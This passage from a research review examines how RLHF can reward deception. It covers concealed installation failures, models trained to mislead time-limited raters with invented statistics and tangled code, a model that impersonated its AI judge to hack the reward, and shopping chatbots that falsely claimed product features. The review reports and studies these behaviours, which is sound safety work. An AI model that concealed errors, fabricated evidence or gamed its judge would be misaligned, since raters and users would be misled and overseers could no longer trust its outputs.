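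Here, "deceptive" means only that the rater's false beliefs increase and the policy scores better, whether or not the agent intends to mislead anyone.

### Suspicious raters

Making raters less trusting would not reliably fix this, as an example from Lang and colleagues shows. An agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. The outcome is worth 11 if both installations succeed, 1 if the agent stops after the driver, −4 if the CUDA installation fails openly, and −5 if the failure is concealed.

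When the log mentions the driver but not CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped or concealed a failure. If the rater thinks concealment has probability $h$, the apparent return is $1 - 6h$. This is higher than −4 when $h$ is below 5/6, so training rewards concealment unless the rater is at least about 83% sure it happened.

A very suspicious rater causes the other problem. Suppose that $h$ is 0.9 and CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing correctly. The agent should stop after installing the driver, but the resulting log has an apparent return of −4.4. This rater prefers even a visible failure to a log that doesn't mention CUDA. Trying CUDA openly has an average return of −2.5, so training favors an attempt that will probably fail.

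Sometimes no way of rating the logs will lead an agent to choose the best action. Suppose an agent can leave a machine visibly broken, fake a repair that always looks finished, or make a real repair that looks finished 95% of the time and otherwise leaves the machine visibly broken. A successful real repair looks the same as a fake one, so both must get the same rating. If "looks finished" gets the higher rating, the agent fakes the repair because the fake always looks finished. If "visibly broken" gets the higher rating, the agent leaves the machine alone. Lang and colleagues use an example with this structure to show that even a rater who chose ratings strategically couldn't always make RLHF select the best action.

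Knowing the agent better helps in principle. Lang and colleagues prove that apparent and true averages are equal if the rater knows exactly which policy produced each log, knows how the environment works and reasons perfectly from both. But the rater would have to do this for every policy that training might produce, so getting used to one agent isn't enough. In the installation example, once an agent logs all its successes, silence reliably means failure, and a rater who learns this will rate silence at −1. Suppressing errors then doesn't improve the rating, but a silent success would also get −1, so training still favors the unnecessary log.

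### Correcting for the rater's beliefs

Developers who knew what the rater believed could interpret the ratings differently. In the installation example, they would know that the 0.6 for silence is an average over two possibilities. If $a$ is the value of a silent success and $b$ the value of a concealed failure, then

$$0.8a + 0.2b = 0.6$$

If the developers also assume that a concealed failure is as bad as an open one, they infer the correct values, $a = 1$ and $b = -1$. Without that assumption, $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$ fit the ratings equally well. An agent trained on those values would do best by failing and concealing the failure.

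Lang and colleagues describe exactly when this ambiguity remains. Let $\mathbf{B}$ be the table of the rater's beliefs, which converts the true returns into an apparent return for each log. Let $\Gamma$ be the operation that adds up the rewards of individual states to give the return of a whole sequence. Two return functions lead to the same choices exactly when they differ by a constant plus some element of

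$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

The first set, $\ker \mathbf{B}$, contains the changes to the returns that average out to zero for every log, so the rater's choices can't reveal them. The second, $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$, contains the changes that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. If the two sets share only zero, the ratings determine the returns. This can happen even when two states look identical. In one example, their separate values can be worked out because the states tend to last for different lengths of time.

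Lang and colleagues tried the correction in a simulation of two installation tasks, with an artificial rater whose beliefs they had set. Ordinary RLHF chose a suboptimal policy in all four settings they tabulated. RLHF that accounted for the rater's beliefs found the best policy in three. In the fourth, the policy still concealed errors because the ratings were ambiguous. The ratings were also ambiguous in theory in one of the three successful settings, and Lang and colleagues attributed that success to luck.

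If the ratings leave no ambiguity about the returns, small enough mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred returns. Otherwise, some return functions that fit the ratings perfectly lead to worse behavior than ordinary RLHF would.

The larger practical obstacle is finding out what raters believe. Nobody forms a probability distribution over everything a computer might have done, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, represent a belief as a list of features, such as how strongly the rater believes that a robot hand grasped the ball. If developers know that the rater wrongly believed in a grasp, they can attribute the good rating to grasping rather than to what the hand actually did. The ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs vary enough across all the observations to cover every combination of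 features that can occur.

Lang and Forré's version also covers raters who see everything but can't evaluate it, such as someone who reads a mathematical proof but can't tell whether it is correct. They suggest using a large AI model to approximate what raters believe, but their work is theoretical and they haven't tested this suggestion.

Raters' beliefs also include expectations about what an agent will do next, which matter when they judge only part of a task. A risky shortcut, for example, is a good start only if the agent is skilled enough to finish it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which priming people to think differently about an agent's abilities changed which partial paths they preferred. So two raters who see the same behavior and want the same result can still give different ratings if they disagree about what the agent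 can do.

### Comparisons hide how much better a reply is

Full information wouldn't remove every limit. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, consider a rater who sees every outcome and never makes a mistake. This rater's comparisons reveal which reply is better but not by how much. In Lang and colleagues' model, the rater is inconsistent, so how often they choose one log over another reveals how much better they think it is.

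Suppose a model can answer questions quickly or carefully. On two-thirds of questions, the quick answer is worth 1 and the careful one 0.9, because the extra checking is tedious. On the rest, the quick answer is wrong and worth 0, while the careful one is worth 0.9. The quick method wins two out of three comparisons but averages only 0.67, compared with 0.9 for the careful method. If the model can't tell in advance which questions are difficult, training on comparisons will favor the quick method. Christiano's bridge example has the same structure.

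Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that, for any starting model and any training method that uses only comparisons, some true values leave the trained model far short of the best model that training could have produced. The ratio between the two grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies available to the starting model. This worst-case result applies when a model can't recognize the right strategy for each question. Zhao and colleagues expect the problem to matter most for habits such as backtracking and double-checking, which usually make an answer slightly worse but occasionally save it. More comparisons wouldn't help, but numerical scores could.

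### An opponent who notices

In all these results, the environment stays the same whatever the agent learns. For example, CUDA doesn't become harder to install because the agent tries more often. But a competitor can learn how a model behaves and adapt to it, so the value of a reply may depend on how often the model gives it. This problem remains even if raters see everything and judge it perfectly.

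Matching pennies shows why. The model and an opponent each choose heads or tails, and the model wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose that past opponents chose heads 60% of the time and that raters, after seeing the results, accurately score each choice by how often it won, giving heads 0.6 and tails 0.4. The analysis that follows is derived from the standard training formulas and is not a published finding.

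If the model chooses heads with probability $p$, its average score is

$$0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$$

This is a straight line, so it is highest at $p = 1$. For any number of replies with fixed scores, the average reward $\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)$ is also linear in the probabilities $\pi(y)$, so always giving one top-scoring reply is optimal. Mixing replies can at best match this, when several share the top score.

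An opponent who has noticed that the model favors heads will choose tails every time. The model's average result against an opponent who exploits its habits fully is

$$-|2p - 1|$$

Against an adaptive opponent, a model that always chooses heads loses 1 per round, and only an even mixture avoids a loss. If the model chooses heads with probability $p$, the opponent can win an average of $|2p-1|$ per round, which is the model's exploitability in this game.

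The drift penalty does produce a mixture. If the starting model chooses heads and tails equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained model's odds of choosing heads are $e^{(0.6-0.4)/0.1} = e^2 = 7.39$ to 1. It chooses heads 88% of the time and loses about 0.76 per round to an opponent who has noticed. Other values of $\beta$ give different results:

| $\beta$ | Share of heads | Average loss per round |
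|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99.995% | 0.9999 |
| 0.1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 55% | 0.10 |

A large $\beta$ helps here only because the starting model was balanced. A starting model that chose heads 80% of the time would still do so after training with equal scores, and would lose 0.6 per round.

Collecting new ratings doesn't solve the problem either. Once opponents have switched to tails, tails wins every round and gets a score of 1, while heads gets 0. Training on those scores with $\beta$ at 0.1 makes the model choose tails almost every time. Opponents can then switch back, which makes the new scores wrong too, and the same thing can happen after each new set of ratings. Showing the model the earlier rounds doesn't solve the problem, because a fixed score for each reply after each history still favors one reply per history, which an opponent who knows the rule can predict.

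Some contests don't require unpredictability. In chess, where both players see the whole board, there is always an optimal move that remains optimal even if the opponent knows it is coming. Predictability is also a weakness only if opponents have a chance to learn the model's habits. Someone who negotiates one salary reveals little, but if a popular assistant recommends the same opening offer to every car buyer, dealers can learn to expect it.

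### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) trains a language model toward a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Although the method's name suggests that it deals with opponents, the players are two language models that each propose a reply to the same prompt, and a player's payoff is the probability that a rater prefers its reply.

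Instead of a reward model, they use a preference model $\mathcal{P}(y \succ y' \mid x)$, which takes two replies and predicts how likely a rater is to prefer $y$ to $y'$. The aim is a model that holds up against any rival:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$$

The equilibrium approach can handle preferences that scores cannot represent. Munos and colleagues imagine three equally large groups of raters, each with one firm preference and otherwise indifferent. Overall, the raters prefer reply 2 to reply 1, reply 1 to reply 3, and reply 3 to reply 2, each by two to one, as in rock-paper-scissors. No set of scores can represent this cycle, but there is an equilibrium, which is to give each reply a third of the time. If one group is slightly smaller than the others, a reward model scores one reply slightly above the others, and maximizing the reward produces only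 that reply, while the equilibrium mixture barely changes.

Munos and colleagues also tested the method on text summarization. Another language model, PaLM 2, chose one Nash-trained model's summaries over an RLHF model's about 60% of the time. The researchers caution that they didn't design the comparison to show which method is better.

Later work uses similar language. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) looks for a model that raters prefer to any "adversarial" policy, and *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) measures an "exploitability gap". In both, the adversary is a competing source of replies. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes the same game with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With this penalty, the game has a single equilibrium, and both players use the same mixed strategy. That strategy depends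 on raters' preferences and the starting model, and people outside the conversation have no influence on it.

When someone asks for help with an offer on a used car, the offer competes against other possible offers, and the seller isn't a player in the game. If 75% of raters prefer the wrong one of two offers, then without a drift penalty the equilibrium is to give the wrong offer every time. Likewise, if 60% of raters prefer heads to tails in matching pennies, the equilibrium is to choose heads every time, which is as exploitable as a strategy can be.

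### Ratings of games between real parties

Some researchers do study preference data from games in which several parties act in the world. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ask which records of play a learner needs to find an equilibrium. They measure its success by the Nash gap, which is the most each player could gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs, summed over all players. The gap is zero at an equilibrium.

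A proof using two small games shows that records of equilibrium play alone aren't enough. In an illustrative version, two negotiators each decide whether to speak first or wait. Speaking first beats waiting in one game and loses to it in the other. If both negotiators make the same choice, they split evenly in either game.

| What the two sides do | Your share if speaking first wins | Your share if waiting wins |
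|---|---|---|
| Both speak first | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both wait | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| You speak first, they wait | 1 | 0 |
| You wait, they speak first | 0 | 1 |

In one game, the equilibrium is for both players to speak first, and in the other, both wait. A learner that collects ratings of only those two situations can't tell the games apart, however many ratings it collects. Whatever strategies it chooses, the Nash gap will be at least 0.5 in one of the games.

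The learner also needs data on what happens when one side departs from the equilibrium and the other doesn't. Zhang and colleagues prove that adequate data on all such one-sided departures is sufficient. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, had already proved that this kind of coverage is necessary in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, for learners that observe rewards directly. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same condition for learning from ratings when some of the data is corrupted. A single agent in a fixed environment needs only good data on the best policy.

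A collection of skilled negotiations can therefore leave out the information most useful to a language model. The model also needs examples of what happens when one side bluffs, stalls or makes an absurd demand and the other keeps to its plan. Zhang and colleagues' experiments in small simulated games are consistent with this, since adding trivial behavior to records of expert play significantly improved the results.

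### How large the effects are

The theorem about hidden states holds whether the increase in overestimation is 1.6 or 0.001. Its practical importance depends on how often failures stay hidden, how much raters trust a clean log and how far training moves the model. If a starting model suppresses 1% of its error messages in the installation example, where suppression raises the apparent return by 1.6, the trained model would suppress about 20% of them with $\beta$ at 0.5 and practically all of them with $\beta$ at 0.1. The proof doesn't provide any of these numbers, and Lang and colleagues' simulations can't either, because the researchers chose the rater's beliefs.

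The loss of 0.76 per round in matching pennies likewise depends on an opponent who has worked out the model's habits and aims only to exploit them. A real seller may never notice those habits, or may care more about closing the deal. Measuring either effect requires real raters, trained language models and opponents who have a chance to adapt.

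## Experiments with raters short of time or information

A rater with a few minutes to check a long piece of work can miss plainly visible errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether preference training makes a model better at convincing such raters that wrong answers are correct, and found a large effect. A later re-examination of the study's code found serious faults in the models' training.

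### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task came from QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. For each question, the model chose between the correct answer and a tempting wrong one, then wrote an argument for its choice. The programming task came from APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test.

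The experiment distinguishes three rewards. The true reward, $R^*$, is 1 if the answer or program is correct and 0 otherwise. The human reward, $R^{\text{human}}$, is 1 if a person with limited time judges it correct. The model trains only on the training reward, $R^{\text{train}}$, which is a cheap automatic stand-in for human judgment.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models as the stand-in. One learned from 8,525 human judgments of answers and arguments about such passages, and the other, more general one from about 39,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' replies. Programming had no comparable collection of human judgments. In a pilot study, people checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so Wen and colleagues set the training reward to 1 for any program that passed the two easiest tests in APPS.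 This crude rule correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

The experiments used two small models with seven billion parameters each, Llama 2 for reading and a DeepSeek coding model for programming. Each model first learned to imitate good examples and then went through reinforcement learning. Afterward, 35 people hired through Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the reading answers. They could see the passage but had only three minutes, and most people need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the option to run their own tests. Raters in both groups earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether a response came from before or after training.

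### More approval without more correct answers

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points for the general reward model.

| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
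| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate, the share of wrong replies that evaluators accept as correct, rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points for programming. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the increase. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, which is worse than random guessing.

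The evaluators put in no less effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on answers to reading questions from both versions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before). Yet depending on the setup, 71% to 90% of them made more mistakes on the trained model's replies.

The evaluators' comments help to explain why. Before training, the reading model often invented irrelevant evidence or began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, the evidence it invented was more convincing. It made up economic statistics for a question about open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. It also picked real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer and kept its argument consistent. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions,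 so evaluators gave up reading it and relied on a few tests, which the faulty programs passed. In one case the program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. The model also made fewer of the obvious errors, such as reading past the end of a list, that evaluators looked for first.

In a further run, Wen and colleagues trained directly on the true reward. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed training reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the larger rise seen earlier.

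### A judge who never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) had planned to build on this work. They report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that when they ran the code for the reading task, each trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. Even before reinforcement learning, the model chose B for 88.5% of questions.

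Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to missing text. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story. The model in training received only the opening of the story, cut to fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and in about 86 to 88% of cases it judged that the shortened story didn't contain enough information to settle the question. An appendix table in the original paper lists the reward models' inputs without the story, but the paper's description of the method doesn't discuss the omission.

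A judge without the story can reward only how plausible an argument sounds, and an example with invented numbers shows what follows. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give each of four replies: the right or wrong answer, with or without a quotation. The quotations that support the right answer are real, and those that support the wrong one are made up. A judge without the story likes quotations, so it gives 1 to any reply with a quotation and 0 to any reply without one. A judge with the story can look quotations up, so it gives 1 to a real one, 0 to none and −1 to a fake. With $\beta = 0.5$, the standard solution from preference training gives these shares:

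| Reply | Starting model | Judge without the story | Judge with the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, real quotation | 25% | 44.0% | 77.6% |
| Right answer, no quotation | 25% | 6.0% | 10.5% |
| Wrong answer, no quotation | 25% | 6.0% | 10.5% |
| Wrong answer, fake quotation | 25% | 44.0% | 1.4% |

When the judge can't read the story, accuracy stays at exactly 50%, while the share of wrong answers that carry a fake quotation rises from 50% to 88%. If hurried people accept 70% of wrong answers with a quotation and 30% of those without, their false positive rate rises from 50% to 65%. That increase comes from training the model with a judge that had no access to the facts, not from anything about hurried people. When the judge can read the story, accuracy rises to 88%, but the model can carry that gain over to new questions only if it can read the story too. Otherwise it has to guess,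 and it can learn only to make its guesses sound good.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both the model and the reward model the whole story. Llama 2 couldn't process texts that long, so they switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and they also had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it fell from about 52% to about 50%. The training reward also rose, so the reward hacking had disappeared.

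In another run, they kept the new model and prompts but withheld the missing text again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The full story therefore accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, but the newer model or the new prompts were enough to stop the decline. They overstate slightly in their summary by attributing all of the reward hacking to the missing text.

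### How much of the finding survives

The re-examination reran only one of the three setups, the reading task with the general reward model, and had no human evaluators. Chandna and colleagues count it as reward hacking when training reward rises and accuracy falls, but the original study's main finding was that people accepted more wrong answers. It is still unknown whether people would find the repaired model's remaining mistakes more convincing than before. The task-specific reward model probably has the same fault, since it wasn't given the story either, but nobody has rerun that experiment with the fault fixed. Each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, which was a lot for an academic group.

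The programming result looks more robust. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and the model had only 384 tokens for its program, which may have encouraged dense code. In the version first posted in December 2025, the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. Even so, the programming task is simplified. The model was rewarded in training for passing two easy tests, so it would naturally do well with evaluators who write easy tests.

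The original team said it had left out the story deliberately. It argued that real raters can't read a long document for every answer and that judges in earlier studies had also worked without the full text. It added that it had never prompted the model to deceive or rewarded it for deceiving, and that many developers without large computing budgets have to shorten long inputs.

This defense is partly reasonable, because raters do skip long documents. But a rater in a hurry can still look up one suspicious quotation, which the reward model could not do, and the judges in those earlier studies had a tool that checked quotations. Cutting the model's own copy of the story is harder to justify as a way to imitate real raters, because it deprived the model of information, which is a separate problem from a rater's lack of time.

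Both sides accept that the incentive exists, which is consistent with the theorem on hidden information. Chandna and colleagues also accept that deployed systems have learned to mislead people, though from user feedback. Neither study shows how large the effect is when developers train on the judgments of paid raters with proper access to the material. The increases of 18 and 24 points come from particular setups, and the one for reading probably greatly overstates the effect in ordinary training.

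### A weak judge with all the information

The effect can occur even when the judge sees the full text, at least with an AI judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style math problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each problem and the complete written solution and judged whether the final answer was right. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

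Accuracy improved at first and then declined while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Showing the judge two solutions side by side, which is closer to ordinary RLHF, made the reward hacking start sooner.

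Kenton and colleagues also handicapped the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its assessment to fewer than fifty words. This made it roughly like a rater in a hurry, and the model exploited it faster. A person, however, would probably notice a solution written as if by its own examiner and could warn colleagues, whereas the judge in the experiment never changed. Still, a judge that sees the whole problem can reward the wrong things if it can't reliably work out the answer.

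### Time, practice and expertise

If raters make mistakes because they lack something, supplying it should help. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this on a realistic task, checking 1,918 factual sentences from replies by Google's Gemini. Unaided raters with internet access were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict of several raters was right 80.6% of the time. After more practice, individual raters from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time, which cut their error rate by about 30%. The researchers didn't randomly assign practice, so other differences between the rounds may have contributed.

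More time also seems to help, though the evidence is less direct because it comes from people evaluating documents rather than rating a chatbot. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), participants with sufficient time were better at judging whether a source was relevant, whether it was trustworthy, and which side it took.

AI judges make more mistakes when they have less information. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. In one test they saw only the last five screenshots. On tasks longer than 16 steps, accuracy fell from 76% to 57% and the false positive rate rose from 20% to 37%, because five screenshots couldn't confirm that all the earlier steps had worked. *ContextRL* (2026) tested judges on 30,000 wrongly approved answers to questions about images and text. The judges caught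 more of the mistakes when they received more reference material. Training on a mixture with more wrongly approved answers made the resulting model worse on most benchmarks, so these errors affect what a model learns.

Collecting more ratings from the same crowd may not make up for a lack of expertise. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares crowd and expert ratings of summaries, using an agreement score where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For consistency with the source, the typical crowd rating scored −0.35 against the experts, while the AI model Gemma 3 scored 0.65. Crowd workers also gave much the same score on all four qualities they were supposed to rate separately. Part of the gap between the crowd and the experts comes from how they used the scale, since experts gave mostly high marks for consistency and crowd workers spread their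 marks out.

Similar gaps appear in emotional conversations. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports that in 48% of the conversations with replies that experts called dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding. A model trained on the crowd's ratings could learn to treat dismissive replies as comforting. However, the experts were also judging the text, and nobody checked whether the recipients felt better.

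### Help from AI assistants

AI assistance can improve ratings or introduce a new source of shared error, depending on what raters see. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that was right 87.7% of the time overall, but only about 60% of the time on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. They gave people those 280 sentences with different amounts of the fact-checker's output. Search results and quoted evidence raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy when the verdict was right but lowered it when the verdict was wrong, so overall accuracy didn't significantly improve.

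The best combination used the AI fact-checker's verdict on sentences where it was confident, and the majority verdict of people with evidence on the rest. Its accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 75.1% for a typical person working alone. Most of that improvement came from the AI system's own accuracy. Once raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the verdict with its reasoning and a confidence score made them less accurate.

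Several studies give judges two opposing AI advisers instead of one. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI systems. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% when two AIs debated. With a single adviser, which argued for the right answer about half the time, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%. When people started with the right answer and the single adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49.3% still had it right at the end.

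Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern with unfamiliar science and technology. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser, a setup meant to represent a rater's situation in RLHF, brought no improvement. People were still wrong about 42% of the time after a debate, but the researchers had deliberately recruited about half the judges from people with a mistaken view of the topic, so this result provides little evidence about how often typical raters would be wrong.

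For AI judges, a critic helps under narrower conditions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. A critic cut the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of repeating them. A single critique brought nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

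These studies measure whether help improves ratings, but the models that wrote the replies weren't trained against the assisted judges. Kenton and colleagues did this training in their mathematics experiment, adding a critic that was rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer instead of collapsing. The method needed a strict word limit because, in early trials without one, the critic won almost every time by writing very long responses, which the judge mistook for good arguments.

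## Experiments that compare immediate ratings with later outcomes

Critics and better evidence help a rater judge a reply before anyone acts on it. Raters can also wait until they have seen, at least in simulation, what the reply led to. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* (short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) by training the same language models on immediate ratings and on delayed ones. Shopping chatbots trained on immediate ratings pleased their customers but sold many of them the wrong product.

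### Why a simulated outcome helps

After a conversation, a user has a state of mind $z$, which includes what they now believe and what they plan to do. Let $s$ be the true state of the world, such as whether a television has the resolution they want, and let $EU(s,z)$ be how well things will turn out on average for that user in that world. The foresight value is the average of $EU$ under the user's own beliefs $b$:

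$$\overrightarrow{V}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

The hindsight value replaces those beliefs with the predictions of a simulator, which depend on the simulator's own information $w$:

$$\overleftarrow{V}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P(\cdot \mid w)}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

The conversation still affects the result of the second formula, because $z$ determines what the user buys. But it no longer affects the judgment of whether the purchase was good, as long as developers keep the conversation out of the simulator's prompt.

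Suppose a shopper needs a television that plays 3D films, and the cheapest one doesn't. Score a suitable purchase as 1, an unsuitable one as −1 and no purchase as 0. If the chatbot falsely claims that the cheapest television plays 3D and the shopper is 90% convinced, buying it has a foresight value of $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. An honest reply that leads to no purchase scores 0. Now suppose a simulator reports how the purchase turned out, and gets the feature wrong 20% of the time. The lie then scores $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$ on average. A more convincing lie could raise the foresight value to 0.95, but its score after the simulated outcome would still be −0.6. The honest reply scores higher on average with any simulator that is right more often than wrong, although a less accurate simulator makes the difference smaller and weakens the training signal.

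This protection is incomplete because a model can learn where the simulator makes mistakes, even though it can't cause them. If a simulator wrongly predicts that every cheap television will last ten years, training will favor recommending cheap ones.

Liang and colleagues also prove that ratings get closer to the user's real interests when the rater sees further ahead. If rewards vary by at most 1 per step and each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, events more than $N$ steps away can change the comparison between two replies by at most $0.9^{N+1}/0.1$. That limit is 1.1 at 20 steps and 0.05 at 50. The proof doesn't show how accurate a simulator has to be.

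### Three advice tasks

In the main task, a chatbot for an online shop advises a customer on three versions of a product, such as a television or a laptop. The chatbot has a table listing each item's price and eight features, with some entries unspecified. The customer has one absolute requirement but can't see the features. After the conversation, the customer buys an item or leaves. The other two tasks work the same way with restaurants and online courses.

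The language model Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) played the customers who supplied the training ratings. It consulted the chatbots of two stores and chose the one with the more satisfactory service. It gave immediate ratings based on the conversations, and hindsight ratings after it was also told whether the item it had bought met its requirement. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 of these comparisons for each task and used them to train chatbots based on Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion).

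A utility score measures the real result. Buying an item that fails the requirement scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. Buying a suitable item scores the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price the customer paid.

In one conversation, the customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Options A and C both had it, and cost \$1,860 and \$1,438 respectively. Option B cost \$1,010, but its resolution wasn't in the table. Buying C would score 1, and buying A would score $1{,}438/1{,}860 = 0.77$. Buying B would score −1, if an unspecified feature counts as missing. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had 8K resolution and was the cheapest, so the customer bought it. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings recommended C.

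### Satisfaction rose while utility fell

In all three tasks, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction and lowered utility. The results for Llama 2 in the shopping task show how far the two measures diverged. Both use a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training method | Ratings | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning | Hindsight, large simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 |
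| Reinforcement learning | Hindsight, chatbot's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Direct preference optimization | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct preference optimization | Hindsight, large simulator | 0.35 | 0.18 |

No purchase scores below −1, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable. Yet customers were almost perfectly satisfied. Hindsight training raised utility to 0.18, which is only a little better than if no customer had bought anything.

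The smaller simulator predicted outcomes less accurately but still gave most of the benefit, which supports the argument that a simulator needn't be perfect. With immediate ratings, reinforcement learning did more damage than direct preference optimization. A likely reason is that the model keeps generating new replies during reinforcement learning, so it has more chances to produce replies that the reward model overrates.

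### What 200 shoppers thought before and after

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and gave each a shopping requirement. Half used a Llama 3 chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on hindsight ratings. Participants could ask about the feature they needed and about prices, and they saw answers the chatbot had generated in advance. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it, and the regret rate is based on those returns.

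| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

These chatbots received similar immediate ratings. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between participants' ratings and how well their purchases turned out. They did find one for the other chatbot, which was more honest. This suggests that training on immediate ratings can remove whatever information those ratings gave about later outcomes, although the study had no untrained chatbot for comparison.

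### The chatbots still had the facts

A false claim about a television could mean that training had impaired the model's understanding of the product table. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Machine Bullshit*, using the same trained models. They varied the table's entry for one feature of the cheapest item, then counted how often the Llama 3 chatbot claimed that the item had the feature. Training on immediate ratings raised the rate of this claim from 11.8% to 67.9% when the item lacked the feature, and from 20.9% to 84.5% when the table left it unspecified.

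The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to answers on multiple-choice questions. Preference training had left most of the model's knowledge of the facts intact but had taught it not to use that knowledge when giving advice. The paper's title borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth.

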